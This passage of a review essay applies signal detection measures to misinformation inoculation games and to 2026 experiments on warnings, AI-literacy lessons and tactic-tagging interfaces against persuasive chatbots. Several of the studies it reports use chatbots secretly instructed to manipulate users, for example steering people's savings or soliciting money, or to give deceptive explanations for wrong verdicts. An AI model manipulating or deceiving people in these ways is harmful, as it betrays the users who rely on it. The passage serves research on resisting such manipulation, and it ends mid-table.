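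Balance does not help if researchers then score the answers in a misleading way. In brain-imaging studies of belief bias, researchers often compare syllogisms where logic and belief give the same answer with syllogisms where they conflict. People do better on the first kind, and researchers had taken this as a sign of a contest between intuitive and logical thinking. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, show that the difference in accuracy only reflects how often people accept each kind of conclusion. With B for believable and U for unbelievable conclusions, it is

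accuracy when they agree − accuracy when they conflict = ½[(H_B + F_B) − (H_U + F_U)]

Each bracket adds the rates at which people accept valid and invalid arguments, so it measures how willing they are to accept arguments, not how well they tell valid from invalid ones. For the 2010 data on syllogisms, the two accuracies are 77% and 54%. A difference of this kind appears even when beliefs aren't involved. Dube, Rotello and Heit gave two groups the same abstract syllogisms, half of them valid, and told one group that 85% were valid and the other that 15% were. Treating the first group's answers as the "believable" ones gives accuracies of 74% and 44%. For the invented reader of AI arguments, the two accuracies are 86% and 46%.

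If the reader in this example had the same d′ but a criterion of 0 for both congenial and uncongenial arguments, they would accept about 62 of the 200 unsound arguments instead of 68. Myside bias therefore has a large effect on which unsound arguments the reader accepts but little effect on how many. This is why it predicts more belief in congenial false headlines and less belief in uncongenial ones.

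A safeguard such as a general warning about AI can also widen the gap between the two criteria if the reader uses it only as a reason to reject arguments for unwelcome conclusions. The criterion for those arguments might rise from 0.59 to 1.19 while the criterion for welcome ones stays at −0.59. The reader would then accept about 24% of the sound unwelcome arguments instead of 46%, and would still accept 54% of the unsound welcome ones. The pooled c would rise only from 0 to about 0.2, which looks like slightly more caution.

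## What misinformation research found when it separated the two measures

Researchers had studied belief in false news for years before anyone calculated d′ and c for it. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, Batailler and colleagues were the first to do so, using other researchers' published data.

The first dataset came from Pennycook and Rand, who asked in 2019 whether people believe false news because they think too little or because they favour their own side. About 3,400 people judged true and false headlines, some friendly to Republicans and some to Democrats, and took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who solved more puzzles believed fewer false headlines, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. Pennycook and Rand concluded that lazy thinking explains belief in false news better than partisan bias does.

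Batailler and colleagues point out that the two explanations concern different measures, so both can be right. Better puzzle-solvers had a higher d′ in both experiments. But people also set a lower c for headlines that suited their politics, and good puzzle-solvers did this as much as anyone else. In the larger experiment, and in the two combined, good puzzle-solvers also had a higher c overall, so they dismissed more headlines of every kind. Some of their success with false headlines therefore came from strictness, which would have looked like better judgment in a study that used only false headlines. People were also better at telling true from false when the headlines suited their politics. In the first of Gawronski, Ng and Luke's experiments, by contrast, political fit made no difference to d′.

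In the second dataset, people first said whether they would share each of a set of headlines, then judged the same headlines mixed with new ones. Pennycook and colleagues had reported that people believed false headlines more if they had seen them before. Batailler and colleagues found that repetition lowered c, so people accepted familiar headlines more readily, whether true or false. Repetition also lowered d′, but the drop was significant only in one of the two experiments and in the combined data. A later study of health claims, *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, also found that both measures predict how readily people take false claims to be true.

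Batailler and colleagues warned that training people to detect fake news could raise d′, c or both. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then checked which of these the best-known training had raised.

### Two games and their reanalysis

The training is a form of *inoculation*, also called prebunking, which teaches people about manipulation techniques before they meet them. The name comes from vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened virus. In Bad News, a browser game developed by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, the player produces fake news and has to gain followers without losing all credibility. It takes about 15 minutes and teaches six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Go Viral! takes about five minutes and covers three techniques common in false claims about COVID-19. People have played Bad News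 more than a million times, and Go Viral! has the support of the UK Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched for studies of such games in which people rated both true and false news. They found five papers, all co-written by Roozenbeek and van der Linden. Most reported that players trusted false items less after the game. Two left the true items out of their main analysis, and one of those didn't mention them at all. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used the raw ratings to calculate AUC and B″_D, the index that runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for stricter readers. Where people took several later tests, the "after" figures in this table are averages.

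| Game and experiment | Players | AUC before | AUC after | B″_D before | B″_D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020, against Tetris | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Bad News, 2020, item set A | 480 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Bad News, 2020, item set B | 480 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Bad News, 2021, first experiment | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
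| Bad News, 2021, second experiment | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Go Viral!, 2021, first study | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Go Viral!, 2021, second study | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

(The 480 people in the two rows for item sets are the same people.)

Players became stricter in every row, significantly so in all but one. AUC rose by at most 0.03. In the five control conditions, where people played Tetris or no game, AUC changed by between −0.01 and 0.02, and B″_D rose by 0.02 to 0.07.

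In the pooled experiments, AUC rose by a standardised 0.17 for the games and 0.09 for the controls, and the difference of 0.08 was far from significant. Strictness rose by 0.57 for the games and 0.16 for the controls, and the difference of 0.41 was significant. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games make people answer "false" more often but have little or no effect on their ability to tell true from false.

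The evidence on strictness is better than the evidence on discernment. The published test statistic for the 0.08 difference in discernment implies a margin of error of about 0.3, so the games' true effect could have been anywhere from about 0.2 worse than Tetris to almost 0.4 better. The reanalysis found no clear gain from the games, but it was too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

### When the true items are too easy

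The largest experiment, from 2019, did show a significant gain in discernment. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute it to the choice of items. The two true items were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players rated these an average of 6.10 out of 7 before the game. They had seen both stories many times, so the game was unlikely to make them doubt either one. Players were less sure about the three false items, which the researchers had invented, such as a report that a pay dispute would delay a season of *Game of Thrones*. If the game made people doubt anything they were unsure of, it would lower ratings mainly for the false items, and AUC would rise.

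The 2020 experiment that compared Bad News with Tetris used true items, such as a report of poor television ratings for the Super Bowl, that were about as obscure as the false ones. People gave true items the top rating about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in 2019. After playing Bad News, people believed both kinds of item less, and AUC did not improve significantly. In the other 2020 paper, the game made players stricter about set A, whose true and false items were harder to tell apart, but not about set B.

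This explanation is plausible, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also call the 2019 gain "almost negligible" because its standardised size was 0.17, which understates it. If the formula that links AUC to d′ applies, the rise in AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 1.66 to 1.90. The standardised figure is small partly because it compares the gain with the spread of individual scores, and each score came from only five items. Two true and three false items make six pairs, so a person's AUC can change only in steps of one twelfth. Such coarse scores vary a lot by chance, which reduces the standardised size of any real gain.

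People who played Go Viral! had a higher AUC a week later, but so did people who played Tetris. The later test used new items, which both groups found easier.

In a 2022 experiment by Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 1,216 people rated seven false posts and two true ones before and after playing the game Bad News. Higham and colleagues analyzed the data and found a higher difference score after the game but almost the same AUC. They also found that players became stricter, with B″_D rising from 0.11 to 0.25.

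### Tests by other researchers

Graham and colleagues' student teams had found that playing Bad News lowered belief in true tweets almost as much as in false ones. In an ROC analysis of all four teams' data, AUC was no higher among people who had played Bad News than among those who had played Tetris, and the data were about eight times as probable if the game made no difference to AUC as if it did. The Bad News players did become stricter than the Tetris group. One team's mean ratings had suggested that the game worked, because belief fell by 0.64 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.36 for true ones, but the ROC analysis did not support this.

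The strongest evidence in favour of the game came from India, where Iyengar, Gupta and Priya tested 1,002 adults in 2022. Using AUC, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated a gain in discernment of 0.45 standard deviations, well above the other results. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the gain may just mean that the second set was easier.

Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the two sets for about half of them. Mean AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and strictness did not change significantly either. Even the people who saw the headlines in the original order did no better after the game, so easier headlines do not fully explain the Indian result. Seabrooke and colleagues planned the sample to detect an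 effect of 0.30, so their result is evidence against a gain of 0.45 but not against a small one. They also had to reuse the original items, which included only two true headlines per set.

Seabrooke and colleagues list several tests of the game in which AUC did rise, but they dismiss the gains as negligible. They look mistaken about one of these, a study of 516 Swedish school students by Axelsson and colleagues. Mean AUC was 0.87 before Bad News and 0.91 after, which Seabrooke and colleagues describe as an effect of only 0.06. Individual AUC scores in this research usually have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a rise of 0.04 would be an effect of roughly 0.2, about the same as in 2019. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the game caused the gain. Leder and colleagues reported a tiny gain in discernment (0.06) when they added exercises with feedback to the game,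 compared with the game alone. In another of their experiments, with 882 people, discernment rose by 0.19 and people became slightly more willing to accept items.

### The reply from the inoculation researchers

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, answered the criticism with the critics' own method. They reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants in a hierarchical Bayesian model, the kind that Trippas and colleagues had used for syllogisms. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, and neither made them more sceptical or more credulous overall. In a newsletter about the dispute, Stafford points out that the pooled ROC curve for inoculated people bows further from the diagonal than the control curve along its whole length, so the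 advantage does not depend on how strict people are. He praises the team for preregistering the work and publishing its data and code.

The team has ties to the interventions. Van der Linden, one of its two corresponding authors, helped to create Bad News, and Stephan Lewandowsky, another member, worked with him on inoculation videos for YouTube. Stafford's main reservation is that all the data came from the research group's own experiments. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to recognise after training, 33 of them are not much better evidence than one. Even so, he became more inclined to think that inoculation works. The critics also have some stake in the debate, since they have developed a rival form of training in which people learn from many examples instead of explicit rules.

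Some of the inoculation researchers accept part of the criticism. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek were among seven psychologists who wrote *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. They accept that some prebunking may slightly lower trust in ambiguous real news, but they also cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation improved discernment. They suggest that growing scepticism may be an artefact of studies that contain more false items than true ones.

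### What other meta-analyses add

Few other meta-analyses can settle the question, because most of their studies did not measure both kinds of error. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants. Its two outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and how likely they are to share it, so it cannot separate better judgment from greater strictness. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* that inoculation improves discernment, but only 12 of their 42 studies reported how well people told credible from false information. Seabrooke and colleagues reply that in the studies both teams analysed, inoculation mostly lowered the credibility of real news too.

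The critics' best support from outside their own group is *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a network meta-analysis of individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. A network meta-analysis compares several treatments at once, including pairs that no single experiment has compared directly. Media literacy training, inoculation and writing letters to older people about misinformation did not improve discrimination, but all three made people stricter. Reminders to think about accuracy, feedback and lessons about bias had no significant effect on either measure.

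These results are weaker evidence about inoculation than the total number of participants suggests, because only 729 people in the main analysis received an inoculation, against 5,015 who received media literacy training. Only 57 received feedback, so the failure to find an effect of feedback is very weak evidence that it has none. An extended analysis with more inoculated people found better discrimination after three to four weeks, but also a stricter criterion.

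One treatment, paying people for correct answers, improved discrimination and left the criterion unchanged, as a safeguard should. Payment doesn't teach people anything about false news, so they must already have had some ability they were not using. A low d′ can therefore reflect low effort as much as low skill, and a lesson might raise it just by making people try harder.

### Why the analyses disagree

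The two sides' results on discernment are closer than their conclusions suggest. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's estimate is consistent with a small gain, and AUC rose slightly in most of their game conditions. Simchon and colleagues had about twice as many participants and used a model that works better when each person rates only a few items, so they could have detected a small gain that the earlier method missed.

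The findings on strictness are harder to reconcile. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a shift in the games, but Simchon and colleagues did not, even though their larger sample and better model should have made a real shift easier to see. The experiments they included probably explain the difference. Videos could account for it if they leave strictness unchanged while games raise it, but Simchon and colleagues report no added bias for either format.

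The consensus statement names an excess of false items as a possible cause. This could have contributed to the stricter judgments in the Bad News experiments, most of which had three to six false items for each true one. But players of Go Viral! also became stricter in two studies with equal numbers of true and false items.

The items are probably the most important difference. In the early Bad News experiments, the researchers wrote most of the false items to illustrate the techniques the game teaches. Someone who has just learned to notice conspiracy theories should find those items easier to reject, but false stories in circulation may not show the techniques as clearly. When Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke tested 282 Americans on a larger set of true and false headlines taken from the internet, Bad News changed neither discernment nor strictness.

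The benefit of inoculation can be narrow. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports results for four kinds of statement: true and false ones that support climate action, and true and false ones that favour delaying it. An inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements for delay, with an effect of 0.11. It had no meaningful effect on the other three kinds, so people did not come to distrust true statements, but they also got no better at recognising false statements for climate action. If the experiment had used only false statements for delay, the result would have looked like a general improvement in spotting falsehoods.

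The evidence supports a small gain in discernment on items that resemble the training, and perhaps none on other items. Whether players also become stricter seems to depend on how uncertain they are about the true items. In a fair test, independent researchers would collect many real-world stories, half of them true and half false, with both halves equally obscure, and give them to people who had played a game, watched a video or done neither.

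### A warning about generative AI

The closest this research comes to AI-written arguments is an experiment on AI-generated news. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to conditions that included short explanatory videos about ChatGPT and Midjourney, which generate text and images. One version showed how people can use these tools to make political disinformation. Another showed how people use them to make art, so that the researchers could separate the effect of a warning from the effect of learning what the tools can do. Participants then judged genuine news and fake news that the researchers had made with AI. Each item had a headline and an image.

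The videos warned people about AI-generated material but gave no tips for recognising it. Tulin and colleagues designed them this way because most news coverage of AI does the same. They expected a warning to make people more suspicious, drawing on the theory that people normally accept what they are told until something gives them a reason to question it.

The videos made people more likely to call news false. The signal-detection analysis found no improvement in their ability to tell genuine from fake news, and a slight overall lean towards judging news false. (The bias index in this study has the opposite sign from c, so negative values mean a tendency to answer "fake".) Safeguard A, the general warning, similarly made the invented reader stricter but no better at judging arguments. Tulin and colleagues conclude that lessons about generative AI need careful design to avoid making people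 trust genuine news even less.

The result is clear for this kind of warning, but it does not rule out that teaching people about AI could improve their judgment, because the videos taught them nothing that would help them sort the items. The leaning towards "false" may also come partly from the experiment itself. According to the same theory, merely asking people whether something is accurate can make them suspicious, and everyone in the experiment was asked. Readers who scroll past the same stories without being asked may be more trusting.

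### From headlines to arguments

Experiments on AI-written arguments could easily repeat the mistakes in this research. An experimenter might use eighteen subtle unsound arguments and three sound ones with conclusions everybody knows are true. A lesson that only made readers more suspicious would seem to improve their judgment, because they would keep accepting the familiar conclusions. Readers need to be equally uncertain about the sound and unsound arguments before the lesson, and the experimenter needs enough sound ones to measure the hit rate properly.

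Lessons may affect discernment more than the games appear to, because an argument gives a reader more to examine than a headline does. Nothing in the invented report about *Game of Thrones* is wrong on its face, so a reader who doesn't follow news about the programme has to rely on plausibility. Seabrooke and colleagues mention an experiment in which people told true headlines from false ones better than chance, although they said they were guessing or using intuition for most of them. An argument states its reasons, and a reader can check whether they support the conclusion.

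Emotional language is only a rough sign that a news story is false, but a false choice between two options is itself a flaw in an argument that depends on it. Someone who learns to recognise false choices can therefore recognise one kind of unsound argument. A lesson that concentrated on style would help less.

News readers can use a publisher's reputation as a shortcut for judging its stories. Batailler and colleagues expect that trust in a source mainly changes how readily people accept its stories, without helping them tell its true stories from its false ones. If one chatbot wrote all the arguments, its reputation could not help a reader separate the sound ones from the unsound ones, although it could still change how readily the reader accepts them (c).

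Length may matter most. Suppose that a reader forms an impression of each step in an argument, with random variation of one standard deviation, and adds these impressions together. An unsound argument has one broken step, which feels weaker than a good step by 2 standard deviations on average. The random variation of the total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so

d′ = 2 / √n

for an argument with n steps. The reader's d′ is 2 for a single step, 1 for four steps and 0.67 for nine. A reader who looks for the weakest step would do better, because the good steps would hide the bad one less. This gives a lesson a definite skill to teach, which a headline does not.

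Under the same assumptions, a general warning does more harm when arguments are long. If it makes every step feel weaker by a quarter of a standard deviation, a one-step argument loses 0.25 standard deviations of felt strength and a nine-step argument loses 0.75, because the doubts add up faster than the random variation. A reader who used to accept 84% of sound arguments of both lengths would now accept 77% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones. Real readers may not add up their impressions like this, and some will skim a long argument and trust it because it looks thorough. But a warning that does little harm when people judge headlines could do much more when they judge careful reasoning, and an experiment with only short items would not reveal it.

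## Warnings and AI-literacy lessons

In 2026, several research teams tested safeguards against chatbots that try to change people's minds. The safeguards ranged from a four-sentence warning to a cartoon dog that barks at suspicious replies, and most made the chatbot less persuasive. In most of these experiments, though, the researchers measured only how much people resisted the AI, not whether they still accepted its good arguments.

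### A warning that halves persuasion

Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their attitude toward a political topic on a 100-point scale, talked with a language model for at least three exchanges and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to move participants away from their first answer, with the direction set at random for those who started near the middle of the scale. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy using either factual or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage.

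Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group also read which side the model would argue.

Without a warning, attitudes moved an average of 8.4 points in the direction the model argued. The warnings reduced this change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). When Orchinik and Rand pooled raw points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced it by about 2 points out of 100. Knowing which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

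A change in attitude reflects only the arguments that readers accept, which is one column of the four-outcome table, and it combines hits (sound arguments accepted) with false alarms (unsound arguments accepted). The two can't be separated because nobody sorted the model's arguments into sound and unsound. There were probably plenty of both, since Orchinik and Rand point out that these issues usually have reasonably compelling arguments on each side. They leave the question of how to keep the benefit of accurate AI to later work.

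Trust in generative AI in general fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which was not significant. This suggests that the warning did not turn people against AI as a whole, but it does not show that they became more discerning. The trust question is about a technology, while discernment is about which arguments a person accepts within a conversation. A customer who hears that car dealers earn commission may discount everything a dealer says about one car, true or false, without thinking less of dealers in general. Trust can also fall when discernment improves, because a reader who learns to notice a chatbot's bad arguments has good reason to trust it less.

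The warning's proportional effect did not vary detectably across topics or between factual and emotional appeals. If the warning had mainly helped people notice weak reasoning, one might expect it to work better against emotional appeals. The lack of a detectable difference is only weak evidence that the warning made people stricter toward arguments in general, because factual appeals can also be unsound and the separate estimates were imprecise.

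### Two ways to halve persuasion

If a chatbot gives the invented reader only unsound arguments, and each one the reader accepts shifts their opinion by the same amount, then halving the chatbot's persuasive effect means cutting the accepted arguments from 50 to 25 in every 100. That takes slightly stronger versions of safeguards A and B.

| | Unsound accepted | Sound accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
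| No safeguard | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Stronger A: only the criterion moves | 25 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Stronger B: discernment improves | 25 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 1.52 | −0.08 |

Both safeguards halve the persuasion, but the stricter reader also rejects 23 sound arguments that they used to accept.

The result is different if only half of the chatbot's arguments are sound. Out of 100, the reader without a safeguard accepts 40 sound and 25 unsound ones, 65 in all. A perfect safeguard would make the reader reject all 25 unsound arguments and keep the 40 sound ones, which cuts persuasion by 38%. To halve persuasion, the reader must also reject some sound arguments. In general, better discernment cannot reduce persuasion by more than the share that came from unsound arguments. With this reader's acceptance rates, discernment alone could produce a cut of 48% only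 if no more than about 40% of the chatbot's arguments were sound. That is possible on contested political questions, but far from certain.

A warning could also halve persuasion without changing how readers judge any argument. A warned reader may agree that each argument is good but remember that the chatbot presents only one side, and so change their opinion less. This is sensible, but neither d′ nor c would reflect it.

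### A lesson in being a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a game lasting about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word, imitates sample answers, and then picks the better of two responses according to a reward. Some of the examples involve persuasion, such as writing weight-loss messages that appeal to credibility or logic. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

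Each of the 274 participants then met one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one asked for money by any means and without a cause, and one helped them book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". The lesson reduced the odds of giving in (the chance of giving in divided by the chance of refusing) by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.34 to 0.99). All three agents succeeded less often with people who had taken the lesson. Fan and colleagues conclude that the lesson built a general resistance that does not distinguish manipulative from legitimate persuasion, which they call a potential limitation.

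This experiment comes closer than the others to filling all four cells, because it includes a good cause and a bad one. But the regression behind the odds ratio has a single term for the lesson, which assumes that the lesson had the same effect on all three agents' odds. About 32% of the control group paid the malicious agent. Combined with the published coefficients, that figure implies that about 76% gave to the charity, and that the lesson lowered these rates to about 22% and 65%, respectively. If gifts to the charity count as hits and payments to the malicious agent as false alarms, d′ is about 1.17 with or without the lesson, and c rises from −0.13 to 0.20. This is the same pattern as safeguard A, but the model would show almost no change in d′ whatever the data, because of that single term.

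The amounts given suggest the opposite. Among people who gave, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity than the control group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the malicious agent ($43.18 against $60.82). If refusals count as zero, the rates above imply that the average gift to the charity was nearly the same in both groups ($47 against $48), while the lesson group's average payment to the malicious agent was about half the control group's ($9 against $20). This looks like discernment, and Fan and colleagues also treat it as a sign that people did not simply spend less on everything.

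The evidence for this is weak. If the six groups were similar in size, only about 15 people in the control group and 10 in the lesson group paid the malicious agent. The lesson changed who gave, so the comparison is between different kinds of givers. Participants also knew that no real money would leave their accounts.

Fan and colleagues class the hotel agent as ethical, and they find it encouraging that people who had taken the lesson rated it as more truthful (6.17 versus 5.31 out of 7). But by their own coding, the agent's most common tactic was biased information, which made up 23.2% of its output, compared with 9.4% of the malicious agent's. The lesson may therefore have encouraged people to overrate the hotel agent's truthfulness.

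Guo and colleagues tested a briefing on persuasion strategies, using false claims written by AI. The briefing reminded participants that a claim is not false just because it uses such a strategy. The gain in discernment was barely significant by AUC, which rose from 0.76 to 0.80, and not significant by the difference score. Participants judged short claims, though, and did not debate a chatbot.

### Naming the tactics as they happen

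Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface displays a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply shows whether it applies emotional, cognitive or social pressure. The user can open the reply to see the relevant words highlighted, along with the tactic's name and the hidden aim it may serve.

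In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions with their savings. Their belief moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, 78% less. Trust that the chatbot had good intentions was 3.51 out of 7 with the interface and 5.02 without it. Interface users also gave worse ratings on the nine other questions about the chatbot and its advice, including whether it was capable and whether the advice was accurate.

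These low ratings were deserved, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. That also means the top row of the four-outcome table is missing, since there were no sound arguments from an honest assistant to accept or reject. Smith and colleagues name indiscriminate distrust as a danger that such an interface must avoid, but their experiment could not detect it. One result suggests that some distrust spilled over to AI assistants in general. After the researchers had revealed the deception to everyone, belief that such assistants have users' best interests at heart had fallen further among participants who had used the interface.

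The tags were also unusually reliable, because the chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply and the interface took the label from that plan. Outside a laboratory, a program would have to recognise tactics from the text alone. When Smith and colleagues tried this, two researchers agreed only moderately on how to label 100 replies, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance. A real version would therefore tag some honest replies, and users who relied on the tags would reject good advice. Users in the experiment could do well just by believing the tags, so their performance is weak evidence of their own ability to judge advice.

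### Alerts, briefings and forced reflection

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared teaching people beforehand with alerting them at the moment of manipulation. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation. The researchers instructed the chatbot to include a manipulative pattern, such as flattery or favouring a brand, in ten of its 28 replies. After each of these replies, participants had to make a choice, and the researchers counted how often they followed the chatbot's suggestion.

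One group had no protection. Two groups read a briefing on the patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. In the other two groups, an animated dog barked and asked a question about the reply when a separate program detected a pattern. One of these could dismiss the question, while the other had to write an answer before continuing.

| | Followed the steered suggestion | Manipulative replies flagged |
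|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert and written answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alert significantly reduced compliance. Flagging did not differ significantly between groups, and 80% of participants flagged no manipulative replies. The groups also did not differ in how much manipulation they said they had noticed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate. Their groups of 30 were too small to detect modest effects, so the comparison between the two kinds of alert is inconclusive.

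A general reluctance to follow the chatbot would also lower compliance without increasing recognition. Checking for this requires the top row of the table, which the published results omit. The experiment could have filled that row, because participants also made choices after some of the chatbot's 18 ordinary replies and could flag any reply. Those data would have shown whether the alerts made people decline ordinary suggestions too.

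Among people who received the dismissible alert, the program missed about one in ten manipulative replies and flagged about four of the 18 ordinary ones. Judged by the script, almost a third of the alerts were therefore false. Two researchers who read a sample of the ordinary replies found manipulation in only 2% of them.

The compliance score has a different problem, which is that it can count reasonable choices as giving in. To produce flattery, the researchers instructed the chatbot to compliment the user's taste and then make a suggestion. Anyone who accepted the suggestion was counted as giving in, though accepting a good suggestion after a hollow compliment is not necessarily a mistake. People accepted 77% of the time, the highest compliance rate for any pattern. The hotel choice is clearer because the chatbot praised the hotel with lower ratings and a higher price. Half of the unprotected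 group chose it, compared with 13% of the group with the dismissible alert. But the researchers did not test whether the alert would also have put people off a better hotel that the chatbot had praised.

### Warnings about an AI that is right

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured what warnings do when the chatbot's case is good. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view, with instructions not to invent evidence. A good case here means one whose conclusion experts accept, which is only a rough guide to the quality of each argument.

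Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. Others read this along with facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The first warning reduced that correction by 23% and the second by 28%. The share of people who abandoned the misconception entirely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one. The chatbot's instructions were the same in every group, so the warnings made people resist an equally good case, which counts as lost hits. People who had read the stronger warning also argued back more.

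A fourth group read a milder notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should not treat them as the final word on contested issues. The notice had no detectable effect, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 17%. This result and Orchinik and Rand's do not together show that a general warning halves manipulation but spares accurate correction. Their warning told people that AI may try to manipulate them, while this notice mentions only bias, and the hit rate from one warning cannot be combined with the false-alarm rate from another.

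Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested something closer to a disclosure of persuasive intent. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 argued against it with evidence. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version and by 9.1 points among people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the warning may well have modestly weakened the effect. But their analysis gives a probability of at least 97% that the informed group kept half or more of the effect.

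This is the most encouraging evidence so far that people told about an AI's aims can still respond to good arguments. It does not show discernment, because the same disclosure was not tested with an AI arguing a bad case. The disclosure also did not mention selective or misleading information, a large part of Orchinik and Rand's warning.

In the same experiment, people showed some resistance to unsupported persuasion even without a safeguard. When the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Participants responded much more to facts than to stories and appeals to empathy, so a general warning could easily weaken a response that was already fairly selective.

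*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used a two-sided version of this experiment, randomly assigning people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to an AI that argued either for it or against it. If half the people on each side were also given the same warning, researchers could directly compare its effect on good and bad persuasion.

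## Experiments that show people both good and bad AI reasoning

A few experiments give the same people both good and bad reasoning, so both kinds of error are visible. In some, the researchers add explanations to an AI's verdicts or change the label that tells readers who wrote a comment. In others, they interrupt users with a question or collect people's judgments before anyone sees the AI's answer. The experiments use news headlines, online comments, work plans and medical images, but not philosophical arguments like those in Cooper and colleagues' dataset. The d′ and c values below are derived from published means and rates, and most are rough.

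### Explanations for right and wrong verdicts

Designers often have AI systems explain their verdicts so that users can check whether the verdicts are right. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations that may be wrong affect people's beliefs. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system gave a verdict and the participant could revise the rating. About half of the participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while the others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

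Every headline came with an explanation for the right verdict, which the researchers call honest, and an explanation for the wrong one, which they call deceptive. One false headline was about a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had said nothing about the event. The deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities.

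Adding up the coefficients of the published regression gives these average final ratings:

| | True headline, AI right | False headline, AI right | True headline, AI wrong | False headline, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 3.62 | 1.68 | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| Verdict and explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 | 2.36 | 2.64 |

When the AI was wrong and gave reasons, people ended up believing false headlines slightly more than true ones. Belief in true headlines averaged 2.36 when the AI explained its wrong verdict and 2.61 when it gave the verdict alone, a difference of 0.25 points. Danry and colleagues report a difference of 0.72, but that is only one of the four coefficients needed to make the comparison.

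These ratings measure belief in headlines. To see how people judged the AI's argument, one can convert the ratings into agreement with the AI. Agreement equals the rating when the AI says "true" and 6 minus the rating when it says "false". Agreement with a correct verdict then corresponds to a hit, and agreement with a wrong verdict to a false alarm.

| | Agreement when AI is right | Agreement when AI is wrong | d′ | c |
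|---|---|---|---|---|
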